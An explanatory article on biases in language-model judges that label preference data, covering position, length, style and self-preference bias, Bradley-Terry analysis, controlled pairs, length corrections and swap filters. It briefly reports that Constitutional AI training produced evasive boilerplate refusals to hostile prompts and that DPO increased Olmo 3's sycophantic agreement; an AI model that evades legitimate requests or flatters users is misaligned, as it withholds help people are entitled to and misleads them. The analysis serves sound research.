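# Debiasing language-model judges that label preference data

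## What does a model judge do when it labels preference data, and what biases its labels?

After a chat model learns to follow instructions, developers usually train it further on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". People used to label these pairs, but now another language model often does it because it is far cheaper than a human annotator. The labeling model, together with the prompt that describes its task, is called a *judge*, and its labels are called *AI feedback*.

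Developers can use a *preference pair* in two kinds of training. In the older kind, they train a reward model to score individual answers, giving chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the chat model close to where it started. Either way, a judge that favours length or bullet points for their own sake passes that preference on to the chat model. Researchers have proposed various corrections, but some may only move a bias from one attribute of the answers to another.

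### One prompt through the pipeline

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the best-documented datasets of this kind. They sent each of 63,967 prompts from six public collections to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They included strong and weak models from the same series so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and style alone would not predict quality.

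GPT-4 scored the answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5, using a written description of what each score meant. For each aspect, it received all four answers in a single prompt and gave a short rationale with every score. Each answer's final score was the average of its four aspect scores.

In one case a user had asked for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct answered in two sentences. GPT-4 wrote two short paragraphs, UltraLM-13B wrote three longer ones, and LLaMA2-70B-Chat produced a greeting, a numbered list and some closing advice. On instruction-following the judge gave Falcon 3, GPT-4 4, and the other two 5 each. Its rationales faulted the two shorter answers for lack of detail. The scores rise with length here, and perhaps they should: the longer answers do cover more. A single case cannot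 settle that. (It does show GPT-4 marking its own answer below two others.)

DPO trains on pairs of answers, so the scores must first be converted into pairs. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the developers of the chat model Zephyr took the top-scoring answer as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the remaining three. If only the instruction-following scores were used, the chosen answer for the vitamin D prompt would be one of the two longest, and the rejected answer would usually be shorter.

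For their reward model Cui and colleagues used 340,025 pairs from the dataset, along with pairs from other sources, and minimised this loss on each:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's output for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The margin $m$ grows with the gap between the judge's two scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as $r(x, y_c)$ increases relative to $r(x, y_r)$, and it does not use the judge's rationale.

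### Before and after UltraFeedback

AI labels go back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, and its format is still used. The judge read a conversation, a principle (for instance, to choose the less harmful response) and two answers marked (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as the label, so a pair could count as 70 to 30 instead of a plain win. They drew the principle at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. They mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

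LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese language models, is an example of current practice. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, sampled four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on prompts about dangerous subjects. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The team used only models under open-source licences to build its training data, so it could not use Claude, Llama or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models as the judge.

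Bai and colleagues used *pairwise judging*, in which the judge is given two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues used *single-answer judging*, in which the judge gets one answer at a time and scores it, and a program then compares the scores. UltraFeedback falls between the two, since the judge scores each answer separately but gets them in the same prompt. Single-answer judging avoids bias from the order of answers, but the judge may apply a looser standard to one answer than to the next. Cui and colleagues suggest this inconsistency as one possible reason that a reward model trained on overall scores, which GPT-4 had given one answer at a time, reached 62.0% accuracy on human comparisons from the WebGPT dataset, while one trained on the four-aspect scores reached 65.2%. The two reward models performed about equally on three other datasets. The cause of the WebGPT gap is unclear because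 the sets of scores differed in both the aspects scored and the use of a shared prompt.

### The biases

A judge has *position bias* when it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, for example by picking whichever answer comes first. Cui and colleagues found this bias in SteamSHP, an open model that reads two answers and outputs which is better. On one set of human-labelled pairs, SteamSHP agreed with the human choice 72.0% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 38.8% when it came second.

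*Verbosity bias* means favouring a longer answer beyond what its content earns, as when a judge rewards a sentence that only restates the previous one in grander terms. *Style bias* means favouring an answer for its formatting, such as headings and bullets, when the content is the same. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested for both using pairs of answers of equal quality. The small model GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate answer in every length pair and the formatted answer in every format pair. But obvious filler counted against an answer, so the judge seems to favour the appearance of substance, for which word count is only a rough proxy. Xu and colleagues found verbosity bias strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The bias still matters for labelling because cost and licences push dataset builders towards cheaper or open models.

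A judge shows *self-preference* when it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies. For example, GPT-4 would score a GPT-4 answer above an equally good one from Falcon. It shows *family preference* when it does the same for a related model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo. Both biases are hard to identify from scores alone, because the favoured answers may actually be better. In UltraFeedback, a GPT model gave the scores and the GPT models had the highest averages on all four aspects, but they may well have been the best models in the pool.

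The problem is harder to see in LLM-jp-4. All four candidate answers come from one model, so the judge can't favor one model family over another. But that model had already been trained on reasoning and answers written mostly by gpt-oss-120b, and the developers had kept only examples to which gpt-oss-120b gave full marks. When gpt-oss-120b then picks the best of the four answers, it could be picking the one most like its own.

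### Why more labels do not help

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on 400 pairs with those of three student annotators. GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, because a tie counted as a third verdict. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a person, but disagreement was common. How much harm this disagreement does depends on whether it is systematic.

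The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes this precise. Each answer has a quality $q$, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of their quality gap, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) sets out:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(q_A - q_B)$$

Equal answers win half the time each, and a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%. An unbiased judge therefore still makes mistakes, mostly on close pairs. To describe a biased judge, Xu and colleagues add terms to the gap. With one for position and one for length, the chance that the judge picks A when A comes first is

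$$\sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \kappa + c\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length, $c$ is the judge's taste for length, and $\kappa$ is the bonus for coming first (when B comes first, $\kappa$ changes sign). The position term is much older than language models; *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver for it. A value of $\kappa = 0.5$ would give the first of two equal, equally long answers 62% of the verdicts. That is in the range that *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports for three judges, which picked the first answer in 61% to 66% of comparisons. Self-preference fits in the same way: *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives each judge an affinity for each model and adds the difference to the gap.

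Suppose B is better than A by 0.4, the two are equally long, and position plays no role. The judge wrongly picks A 40% of the time, which is a poor record. But over 1,000 independent verdicts A collects about 400, give or take 15, and the majority is right. Now let A be longer, by enough that the length term adds 0.6 in its favour. The total gap becomes 0.2 on A's side, and A wins 55% of verdicts. A thousand more verdicts, or a million, only fix that 55% more exactly. Xu and colleagues prove the general case for a closely related model: a ranking that ignores length converges on quality plus the length bonus, and further comparisons never remove the error. (Nor can comparisons alone show how much of the sum is bonus, which they also prove.)

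Dataset builders seldom collect a thousand verdicts on one pair, so the averaging happens across pairs as the reward model trains. Without its margin, the reward-model loss given earlier is the Bradley-Terry model with $r$ in place of $q$, and $r$ can depend on anything in an answer's text. Random mistakes don't depend on the text, so they largely cancel over many pairs. Because length is a feature of the text, $r$ can learn the length bonus and will tend towards quality plus that bonus.

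Position bias has a different effect because the reward model isn't given an answer's position in the judge's prompt. If the builder shuffles the order of the answers, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. If the stronger model's answer always comes first, the bias systematically favors that model.

These datasets are large enough for small biases to affect training. If a judge labels 100,000 pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer one 55% of the time, the longer answer wins 55,000 times. An unbiased judge would pick it about 50,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 158, so the excess is more than thirty standard deviations. Someone who checked 200 of those pairs by hand would typically find a split of about 110 to 90 and might reasonably attribute it to chance.

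### Labelling is not benchmarking

Much of the research on judges concerns benchmarks, where a judge's scores rank finished models. Liu and colleagues used judges both for benchmarks and to label preference data, under quite different rules. For their benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scored the answers to fixed sets of questions, and they averaged three runs. Averaging reduces random variation in the scores but not bias. They could not reasonably discard the questions that the judge scored inconsistently, because that would change the test and probably make it easier.

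A dataset builder can discard any pair. For helpfulness, Liu and colleagues kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. To limit length bias, they also dropped every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models.

Discarding pairs can itself bias the data. The 2-point rule removes close calls, where random error matters most. But it uses the gap between the judge's scores, which already includes any length bonus, so it favours pairs in which length helped the winner. The 1.5 limit caps that effect within each pair, but the chosen answer could still be the longer one in nearly all pairs.

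*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of language models, notes that chosen answers in preference data are often much longer than rejected ones. It found the same gap in pairs that no judge had labelled. In those pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and large models write more. A length gap in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that its judge is biased toward long answers.

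Models pick up traits from preference pairs that nobody intended to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo 3 sided with users out of deference more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training only on pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, so the judge was not the main cause.

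In Constitutional AI, when Bai and colleagues trained too long against their partly AI-labelled preference model, the chat model began to answer most of the hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the judge's principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though they assessed this only by reading the outputs. They had seen a similar problem with human labels in earlier work, where they told crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer. Refusing to engage is about as harmless as an answer can be, and they think those labels likely taught their preference models to reward evasiveness.

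## How can bias be told apart from good judgement?

In the vitamin D example, a judge that favoured length would have given much the same scores as one that rewarded coverage. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) addresses this by dividing an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers traits that don't depend on length, such as consistency and freedom from toxicity. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. A judge that picks the longer answer only for its extra information has no verbosity bias.

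People like longer answers too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a length preference of 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for model judges. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures length bias relative to human preferences. It uses pairs that people have already labelled and compares how often the judge agrees with them when they chose the longer answer and when they did not. Length bias is the first rate minus the second. A judge that agreed with people on 80% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and on 60% of the others would have a length bias of +0.20. A judge that exactly copied the human preference for padding would score zero, so the measure suits developers who want to predict what people will choose, but not those who want to identify the better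 answer.

### Controlled pairs

Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so researchers also build *controlled pairs*, which differ in only one attribute and have a known right verdict. The simplest kind contains the same answer twice, so any consistent preference must come from the position or from the labels "A" and "B".

To test for verbosity bias, a researcher can pad an answer with sentences that add no content. The judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter version. Cutting an answer short creates a pair in which the longer version is better, which can reveal a bias against length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses both padded and shortened pairs, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every shortened pair right. To test for style bias, the researcher keeps the words and adds headings or bullets. A mild preference for the formatted version isn't clearly a mistake,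 since some readers find lists easier to use.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares models' style preferences with people's, using altered answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. For reward models, the gap was smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. Some apparent style bias in models may therefore be a preference that people share.

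Testing a judge on several versions of one pair can show which attribute it is reacting to. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and evidence blocks to one of two answers with the same substance. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time, although it could have called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time. Because the additions also made the answer longer, Zhao and colleagues tested versions with only extra length, only source labels or only evidence text. Source labels accounted for most of the effect and length did not explain it, so a length penalty would have targeted the wrong attribute.

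(Self-preference needs a different design because a model's style and the quality of its text come together, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.)

In a harder kind of controlled pair, the attribute favours the worse answer. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to separate bias from plain error. A judge that accepts a wrong square root because it can't calculate the right one has made a plain error, whereas a biased judge changes its verdict because of an irrelevant attribute, even though the quality of the answers stays the same. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs that people had labelled and had a model rewrite the better answer to weaken an attribute such as length, and the worse answer to strengthen it. They then measured how often each judge got the rewritten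 pairs wrong, counting only pairs it had got right before. For length, the share was 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B and 11.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, all of which are now old models.

This measure has three weaknesses. An unbiased judge with a 90% chance of being right on each call would still lose about 10% of its correct verdicts the second time. The position test always moves the better answer from first place to second, so a judge that favours second place passes it. The team also had Gemini-2.5-Pro recheck the rewritten pairs and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human label, which left 291 of 500 length pairs. The rewriting had probably changed which answer was better in some of the dropped pairs, but Gemini may have misjudged others, and those would be the hardest tests.

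A model told to lengthen an answer may also tidy the grammar or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) reduces the resulting error with a second rewrite that reverses the first. It then compares the two rewritten versions, so any stray change the model makes both times cancels out.

Sometimes an apparent bias comes from an ordinary bug. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had a model write wrong answers in Turkish to pair with correct ones. His program limited the judges' verdicts to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and accidentally applied the same limit to the model writing the answers, so many of them broke off after a few words. One judge, GLM, then picked the correct answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when he went from 50 items to 500, and again in a controlled experiment with a different model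 writing the answers. It disappeared when he raised the limit. The bug had also distorted a real formatting bias, changing its size and in one case its sign. He found the bug by reading the raw answers, and recommends reading fifteen to twenty per condition before computing anything. Edits made by a program, such as replacing a number, are safer because a string comparison shows whether the edit took place.

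### Inconsistency between runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt in the same order. Wei and colleagues call this flipping noise and measure it by asking five times. Let $a$ be the judge's underlying accuracy and $f$ the chance that a verdict flips. The observed accuracy is then $a(1-f) + (1-a)f$, which they solve for $a$:

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - f}{1 - 2f}$$

Setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's output) to zero doesn't remove all the noise. On pairs of summaries, GPT-4o flipped 2.3% of its verdicts when the human-preferred summary came first and 2.9% when it came second. At a temperature of 0.7, the rates were 5.4% and 7.3%.

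Wei and colleagues define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first minus its accuracy when the better answer comes second. If noise flips the same fraction $f$ of verdicts in both orders, it multiplies this difference by $1-2f$. A true bias of 0.20 would be measured as 0.12 if a fifth of verdicts flipped. Noise therefore makes position bias look smaller, but it also lowers position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. With $f$ at 3%, a judge without any position bias would still give inconsistent verdicts on about 6% of swapped pairs. Over many such pairs, its inconsistent verdicts would favor the first position about as often as the second, while a biased judge's would favor one position more often.

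A judge can be stable and still badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge tested, 0.992 out of 1, but one of the worst position-bias scores, 0.192. It kept choosing the same position, so more runs would not have corrected the bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 runs per question and found little gain in reliability after about 20.

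Judging each pair in both orders separates position bias from the judge's preference between the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves this for a judge whose only bias is a constant bonus for one position. Suppose the judge picks A 73% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. In log-odds, the inputs to the logistic function $\sigma$, these rates are about 1 and 0. The first is the quality gap plus the position bonus $\kappa$, and the second is the gap minus $\kappa$, so the gap and $\kappa$ must each be about 0.5. With only the first order, a gap of 1 and no position bias would fit equally well.

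*BayesJudge* also proves that forced choices hide ties. If A wins 60% of forced verdicts, the judge may prefer A 60% of the time and B 40%. Or it may prefer A 20% of the time, find a tie the other 80%, and split those ties evenly. This matters for padded and reformatted pairs, where a tie is often the right verdict.

### Why comparisons cannot isolate a length bonus

A similar calculation does not work for length. Xu and colleagues prove that a judge's verdicts contain no information about the size of the bonus it gives for length. Many corrections still try to estimate that bonus by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model and fitting it to the verdicts, then subtract the estimate.

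Take any fitted set of qualities $q$ and any length coefficient $c$. Choose any number $\delta$, add $\delta\ell_i$ to the quality of every answer $i$, where $\ell_i$ is its length, and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The log-odds that A beats B, with A shown first, become

$$(q_A + \delta\ell_A) - (q_B + \delta\ell_B) + (c - \delta)(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \kappa$$
$$= q_A - q_B + c\,(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \kappa$$

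The terms in $\delta$ cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. The same proof works for formatting or any other fixed attribute of an answer, not just length.

In the earlier example, B was better by 0.4, but the judge added 0.6 for A's length, so A won 55% of verdicts. If A is one unit longer than B, setting $\delta = 0.6$ gives the same predicted 55%, but with an unbiased judge and A better by 0.2.

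Comparing other pairs doesn't help separate the judge's bonus for length from real quality. Suppose every answer is either long or short. Comparing answers of the same length shows which is best within each group. Only comparisons between a long answer and a short one link the two groups, and they all include the same bonus. The long answers could all be better or worse relative to the short ones than they appear, and the judge's verdicts would be the same.

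The position term $\kappa$ can be separated from answer quality because position is a property of the prompt, not of the answer. The same answer can come first in one comparison and second in another. Its quality could absorb a change in $\kappa$ only by being higher when the answer comes first, but the model gives each answer a single quality.

Xu and colleagues also checked this on real verdicts. They fixed $c$ at several values up to 1 above or below the estimate, refitted everything else each time, and recorded how well the model explained the verdicts. They measured fit in nats, units of log-likelihood; an increase of 1 nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. In all 48 pools of answers, the fit changed by 0.0000 nats across the whole range. This was true even of the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

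A program that fits such a model will still print a value for $c$. The value comes from the prior, the assumption built into the model about which values are likely. With the usual choice, and a weak prior on $c$, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat c \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\varphi, \ell)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}, \qquad \varphi = q + c\,\ell$$

where $\varphi$ is apparent quality, which is what the verdicts do reveal. This is the slope of a regression line of apparent quality on length. The model attributes to bias everything in apparent quality that rises with length, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to length.

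### Showing the same content at two lengths

Telling bias apart from good judgement takes better data, not just more of it. Xu and colleagues constructed answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer combined six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They wrote every answer in a terse version and a long version, which added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. Because the two versions have the same content, the model can assign them the same quality. Quality then cancels when the judge compares them, and the log-odds are $c\,(\ell_{\text{long}} - \ell_{\text{terse}}) + \kappa$. Having the comparison in both orders allows $\kappa$ to be removed and $c$ to be estimated.

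They call this *paired rendering*. With 8 contents, the verdicts carried 10.8 nats of information about $c$, enough to make the best value in the range about 49,000 times as probable as the worst. This rose to 30.8 nats with 15 contents, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40. The same verdicts carried no information about $c$ when the analysis gave each version its own quality.

Here, $c$ measures bias because the experimenters made sure that the two versions were equally good. If a model had written the long versions and added a useful detail, $c$ would count the judge's preference for that detail as bias. The judge's preference for empty clauses about the Moon also may not match its preference for length in a chat model's actual answers, where the extra words usually serve a purpose.

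### Where a length correction helped and where it hurt

Xu and colleagues tried length corrections on several kinds of data. On the Moon answers, the task was to find the five entirely correct answers among thirty, and recall is the share of those five that the judge ranked in its top five. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human scores, and Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. LLMBar contains pairs of answers with human labels. In its "adversarial" subsets, which include Neighbor and Manual, the worse answer looks better on the surface.

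| Data | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | Does length go with quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon answers, five biased judges | recall | 0.61 | 0.85 | No, by construction |
| LLMBar Neighbor | agreement with labels | 0.58 | 0.86 | No, the better answer is usually shorter |
| LLMBar Manual | agreement with labels | 0.63 | 0.80 | No |
| LLMBar Natural | agreement with labels | 0.94 | 0.93 | About as much as the judge assumes |
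| SummEval | recall | 0.52 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Nectar | recall | 0.58 | 0.52 | Yes |

Removing the influence of length brought the judge closer to the right answer where length was irrelevant or misleading (last column). On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed a real sign of quality.

Xu and colleagues fitted the LLMBar correction using human labels and tested it on held-out pairs, so the gains don't show that anyone could have found the correction from the judge's verdicts alone. The Neighbor gain is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, preferred the longer answer in 40% of those pairs, while human labelers preferred it in only 13%, so a rule that ignored the judge and always chose the shorter answer would score about 0.87. The result confirms that length misled the judge on those pairs, but it is weak evidence that the judge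 has good judgement apart from this bias.

Nectar uses GPT-4's own rankings as the correct answers, and Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 rewards detail. If GPT-4 and the cheaper judge shared a length bias, a correction that removed it would look harmful on this test. SummEval uses human scores, so it is better evidence of harm.

On the Moon answers, Xu and colleagues also tried the usual remedy for position bias, judging in both orders and taking a majority vote, but recall stayed at 0.61. Subtracting the part of each answer's score that length predicted raised recall to 0.85, as high as their full model. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for length, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The gain from the length correction averaged 0.24 across the five judges, though only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had enough pools for a significant result on their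 own. For judges without much length bias, the correction helped little and sometimes lowered recall, as with Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

In simulations, the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation between answer length and quality increased. The correction began to do harm at a correlation of 0.22 for a weakly biased judge and 0.60 for a very biased one. A dataset builder can't use these as thresholds, because measuring the correlation in a new dataset would require knowing the quality of its answers.

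### Trusted anchors

A builder can collect a small number of reliable labels, or *trusted anchors*, and test the correction on them. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. They repeated this decision 6,000 times for each number of anchors, using 60 pools and five judges. With 5 anchors, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice. With 10 or more, it never did. But the 6,000 decisions reuse the same 60 pools, and no failures in 60 pools is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

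The rule is conservative and often leaves the correction off when it would help. In cases where length really was misleading, it applied the correction only 34% of the time with 10 anchors and 59% with 40. Recall in those cases with 40 anchors was 0.76, about halfway between never correcting (0.61) and always correcting (0.85).

Labelling forty anchors with a strong judge model costs about $0.14, while all the cheap judge's comparisons in a pool cost $0.014. If a hundred similar pools share one decision, the anchors add about 10% to the cost. Human labels would cost more but might be worth it, because anchors from a strong judge pass on that judge's biases, much as GPT-4's rankings do in Nectar.

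Sharing the decision also assumes that length means the same thing in every pool. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the related practice of using labelled examples to correct a judge's estimate of a model's performance. When evaluators applied the same calibration to two models, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. Preference data often mixes answers from many models, so a correction checked against anchors from only one or two of them could be wrong for the rest.

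### Reduction or shift

A correction counts as a *reduction* if it meets three conditions: the target bias shrinks, agreement with independent labels does not fall, and no other measured bias grows. Controlled pairs are the natural test of the first condition, but they aren't enough on their own, since a judge that called every pair a tie would pass on every pair that differs only in padding. Checking agreement with labels would catch this, provided the labels come from people or another source that doesn't share the judge's bias. The labelled sample also has to be large enough. With 200 pairs and agreement around 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. The third condition covers only the biases that researchers measure. If they tested only length, they would miss a new preference for citations.

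A correction is a *shift* if the target bias shrinks but comes back in another form. The bias may reverse, as when a judge told to distrust long answers starts to pick truncated ones. It may move to another attribute, as when the judge starts rewarding headings instead of length. It may also move to another model family. For example, replacing a GPT judge with a Claude judge could replace a preference for GPT answers with one for Claude answers. Or the bias may reappear in the choice of which pairs to keep.

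Zhao and colleagues found that giving judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations can bias which pairs stay in a dataset. When the answer with citations was slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 had picked it 50.5% of the time, and the strict instructions reduced this to zero. The judges also remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct, and the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators had both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs, but the stricter instructions turned many correct verdicts into ties. A dataset builder who discards ties would lose those pairs and keep the ones with obvious mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues instead used one model call to remove the citation formatting and another to judge the result, the judges picked the complete answer in at least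 96.5% of cases.

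## Does judging each pair in both orders remove position bias?

Judging a pair in both orders produces two verdicts, but a preference pair needs one label. Dataset builders have four ways to handle order, which differ mainly in what they do when the verdicts disagree.

*Random order* uses the least compute. A program shuffles the two answers, the judge gives one verdict, and the builder keeps it without learning whether the other order would have changed it. The other three methods have the judge read each pair in both orders. *Averaging* combines the two results into a soft label, such as 60 to 40. If the verdicts disagree, the *tie rule* records a tie, while the *swap filter* discards the pair. The tie rule suits benchmarks, where every question has to count. DPO in its usual form can't use ties, so a builder who records them will probably end up dropping them, which has the same effect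 as using the swap filter.

Judging answers in every order takes more calls as the list gets longer. Seven answers to one prompt, as in Nectar, can appear in 5,040 orders. Splitting them into 21 pairs and judging each pair in both orders takes 42 calls.

### Where averaging came from

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare two answers to each of 80 questions, one from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead, with Vicuna winning on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgement.

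Wang and colleagues changed the procedure so that the judge wrote its explanation before its scores, and did this several times in each order. They then averaged all the scores for each answer. Three of the researchers had labelled the 80 pairs by hand, and their majority vote served as the answer key.

| Procedure | Samples per pair | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 1 | 52.7% | 44.4% |
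| Explanation first | 1 | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, one order | 6 | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, both orders | 6 | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The last two rows use the same number of samples, so comparing them isolates the effect of swapping. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 (about one question out of 80) and 3.1 for ChatGPT (about two or three questions). The one-order rows already used a random order, which may be why swapping added so little. Most of the improvement came from writing the explanation first and sampling more often.

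To label preferences, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a judge from Google's PaLM 2 family read two answers and assign probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". They ran it again with the answers reversed, averaged the two results, and used the averages as soft labels to train a reward model. They found position bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on these labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. With a judge the same size as the model being trained, the figure was 68%, so even a small judge's averaged labels were useful. But Lee and colleagues averaged the labels in all of these runs, so the results don't show whether random order would have worked as well.

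### What averaging does to a preference

Let $\Delta$ be the judge's log-odds for A without the effect of position. It combines the real difference in quality with any bonus for length, style and so on. As before, $\kappa$ is the bonus for coming first. The judge picks A with probability $\sigma(\Delta + \kappa)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(\Delta - \kappa)$ when A comes second.

If $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, the judge picks A 82% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, for an average of 60%. A judge with the same preference and no position bias would pick A 62% of the time. Averaging therefore puts the label on the correct side of 50% but slightly weakens it. With $\kappa = 2$, the average falls to 55%.

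*DIAL* includes a general version of this objection. Averaged probabilities usually don't fit a Bradley-Terry model with a single quality for each item, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the gap. At $\kappa = 2$, averaging shrinks a gap of 0.5 by more than half, to 0.21, and a gap of 4 by about a third, to 2.74. A reward model trained on averaged labels will tend to learn these compressed gaps, although the direction of each preference is still right.

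Judging each pair once, in a random order, gives the same expected loss as judging it in both orders and averaging the verdicts, with half the calls. The usual reward-model loss is linear in the label, so a verdict that favors A 60% of the time has the same expected loss as a fixed label of 60% A and 40% B. Single verdicts are noisier, but a builder with a fixed budget could use the saved calls to label twice as many pairs, which might well be a better use of the money.

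If the judge's probabilities are available, as they were to Lee and colleagues, a builder can average the log-odds instead:

$$\frac{(\Delta + \kappa) + (\Delta - \kappa)}{2} = \Delta$$

This removes $\kappa$ without shrinking anything. *BayesJudge* uses the same arithmetic to separate position from preference. The method depends on the judge's token probabilities following the model, and when a judge puts 99.9% on one token, that probability may not be so precise.

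### What the swap filter does to a preference

The following figures for the filter's effect are calculated from the model, not measured on any judge. They assume that the two verdicts are independent given $\Delta$ and $\kappa$, that appearing first helps either answer equally, and that the judge never calls a tie.

A pair survives if both verdicts go to A or both go to B:

$$P(\text{both A}) = \sigma(\Delta + \kappa)\,\sigma(\Delta - \kappa)$$
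$$P(\text{both B}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \kappa)\,\sigma(-\Delta + \kappa)$$

Because $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^{z}$, the odds of A among the surviving pairs are

$$\frac{P(\text{both A})}{P(\text{both B})} = e^{\Delta + \kappa}\, e^{\Delta - \kappa} = e^{2\Delta}$$

The position term cancels, so on this model the filter does remove position bias from the labels that remain. But the log-odds are now $2\Delta$, twice what an unbiased judge would give. For $\Delta = 0.5$ the numbers are:

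| Position bonus $\kappa$ | Pairs kept | A's share with random order or averaging | A's share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 42% | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 23% | 55% | 73% |

A stronger position bias changes only how many pairs are kept. At $\kappa = 1$, getting 100,000 labelled pairs of this kind takes about 474,000 calls. Even a judge with no position bias loses 47% of the pairs to ordinary noise.

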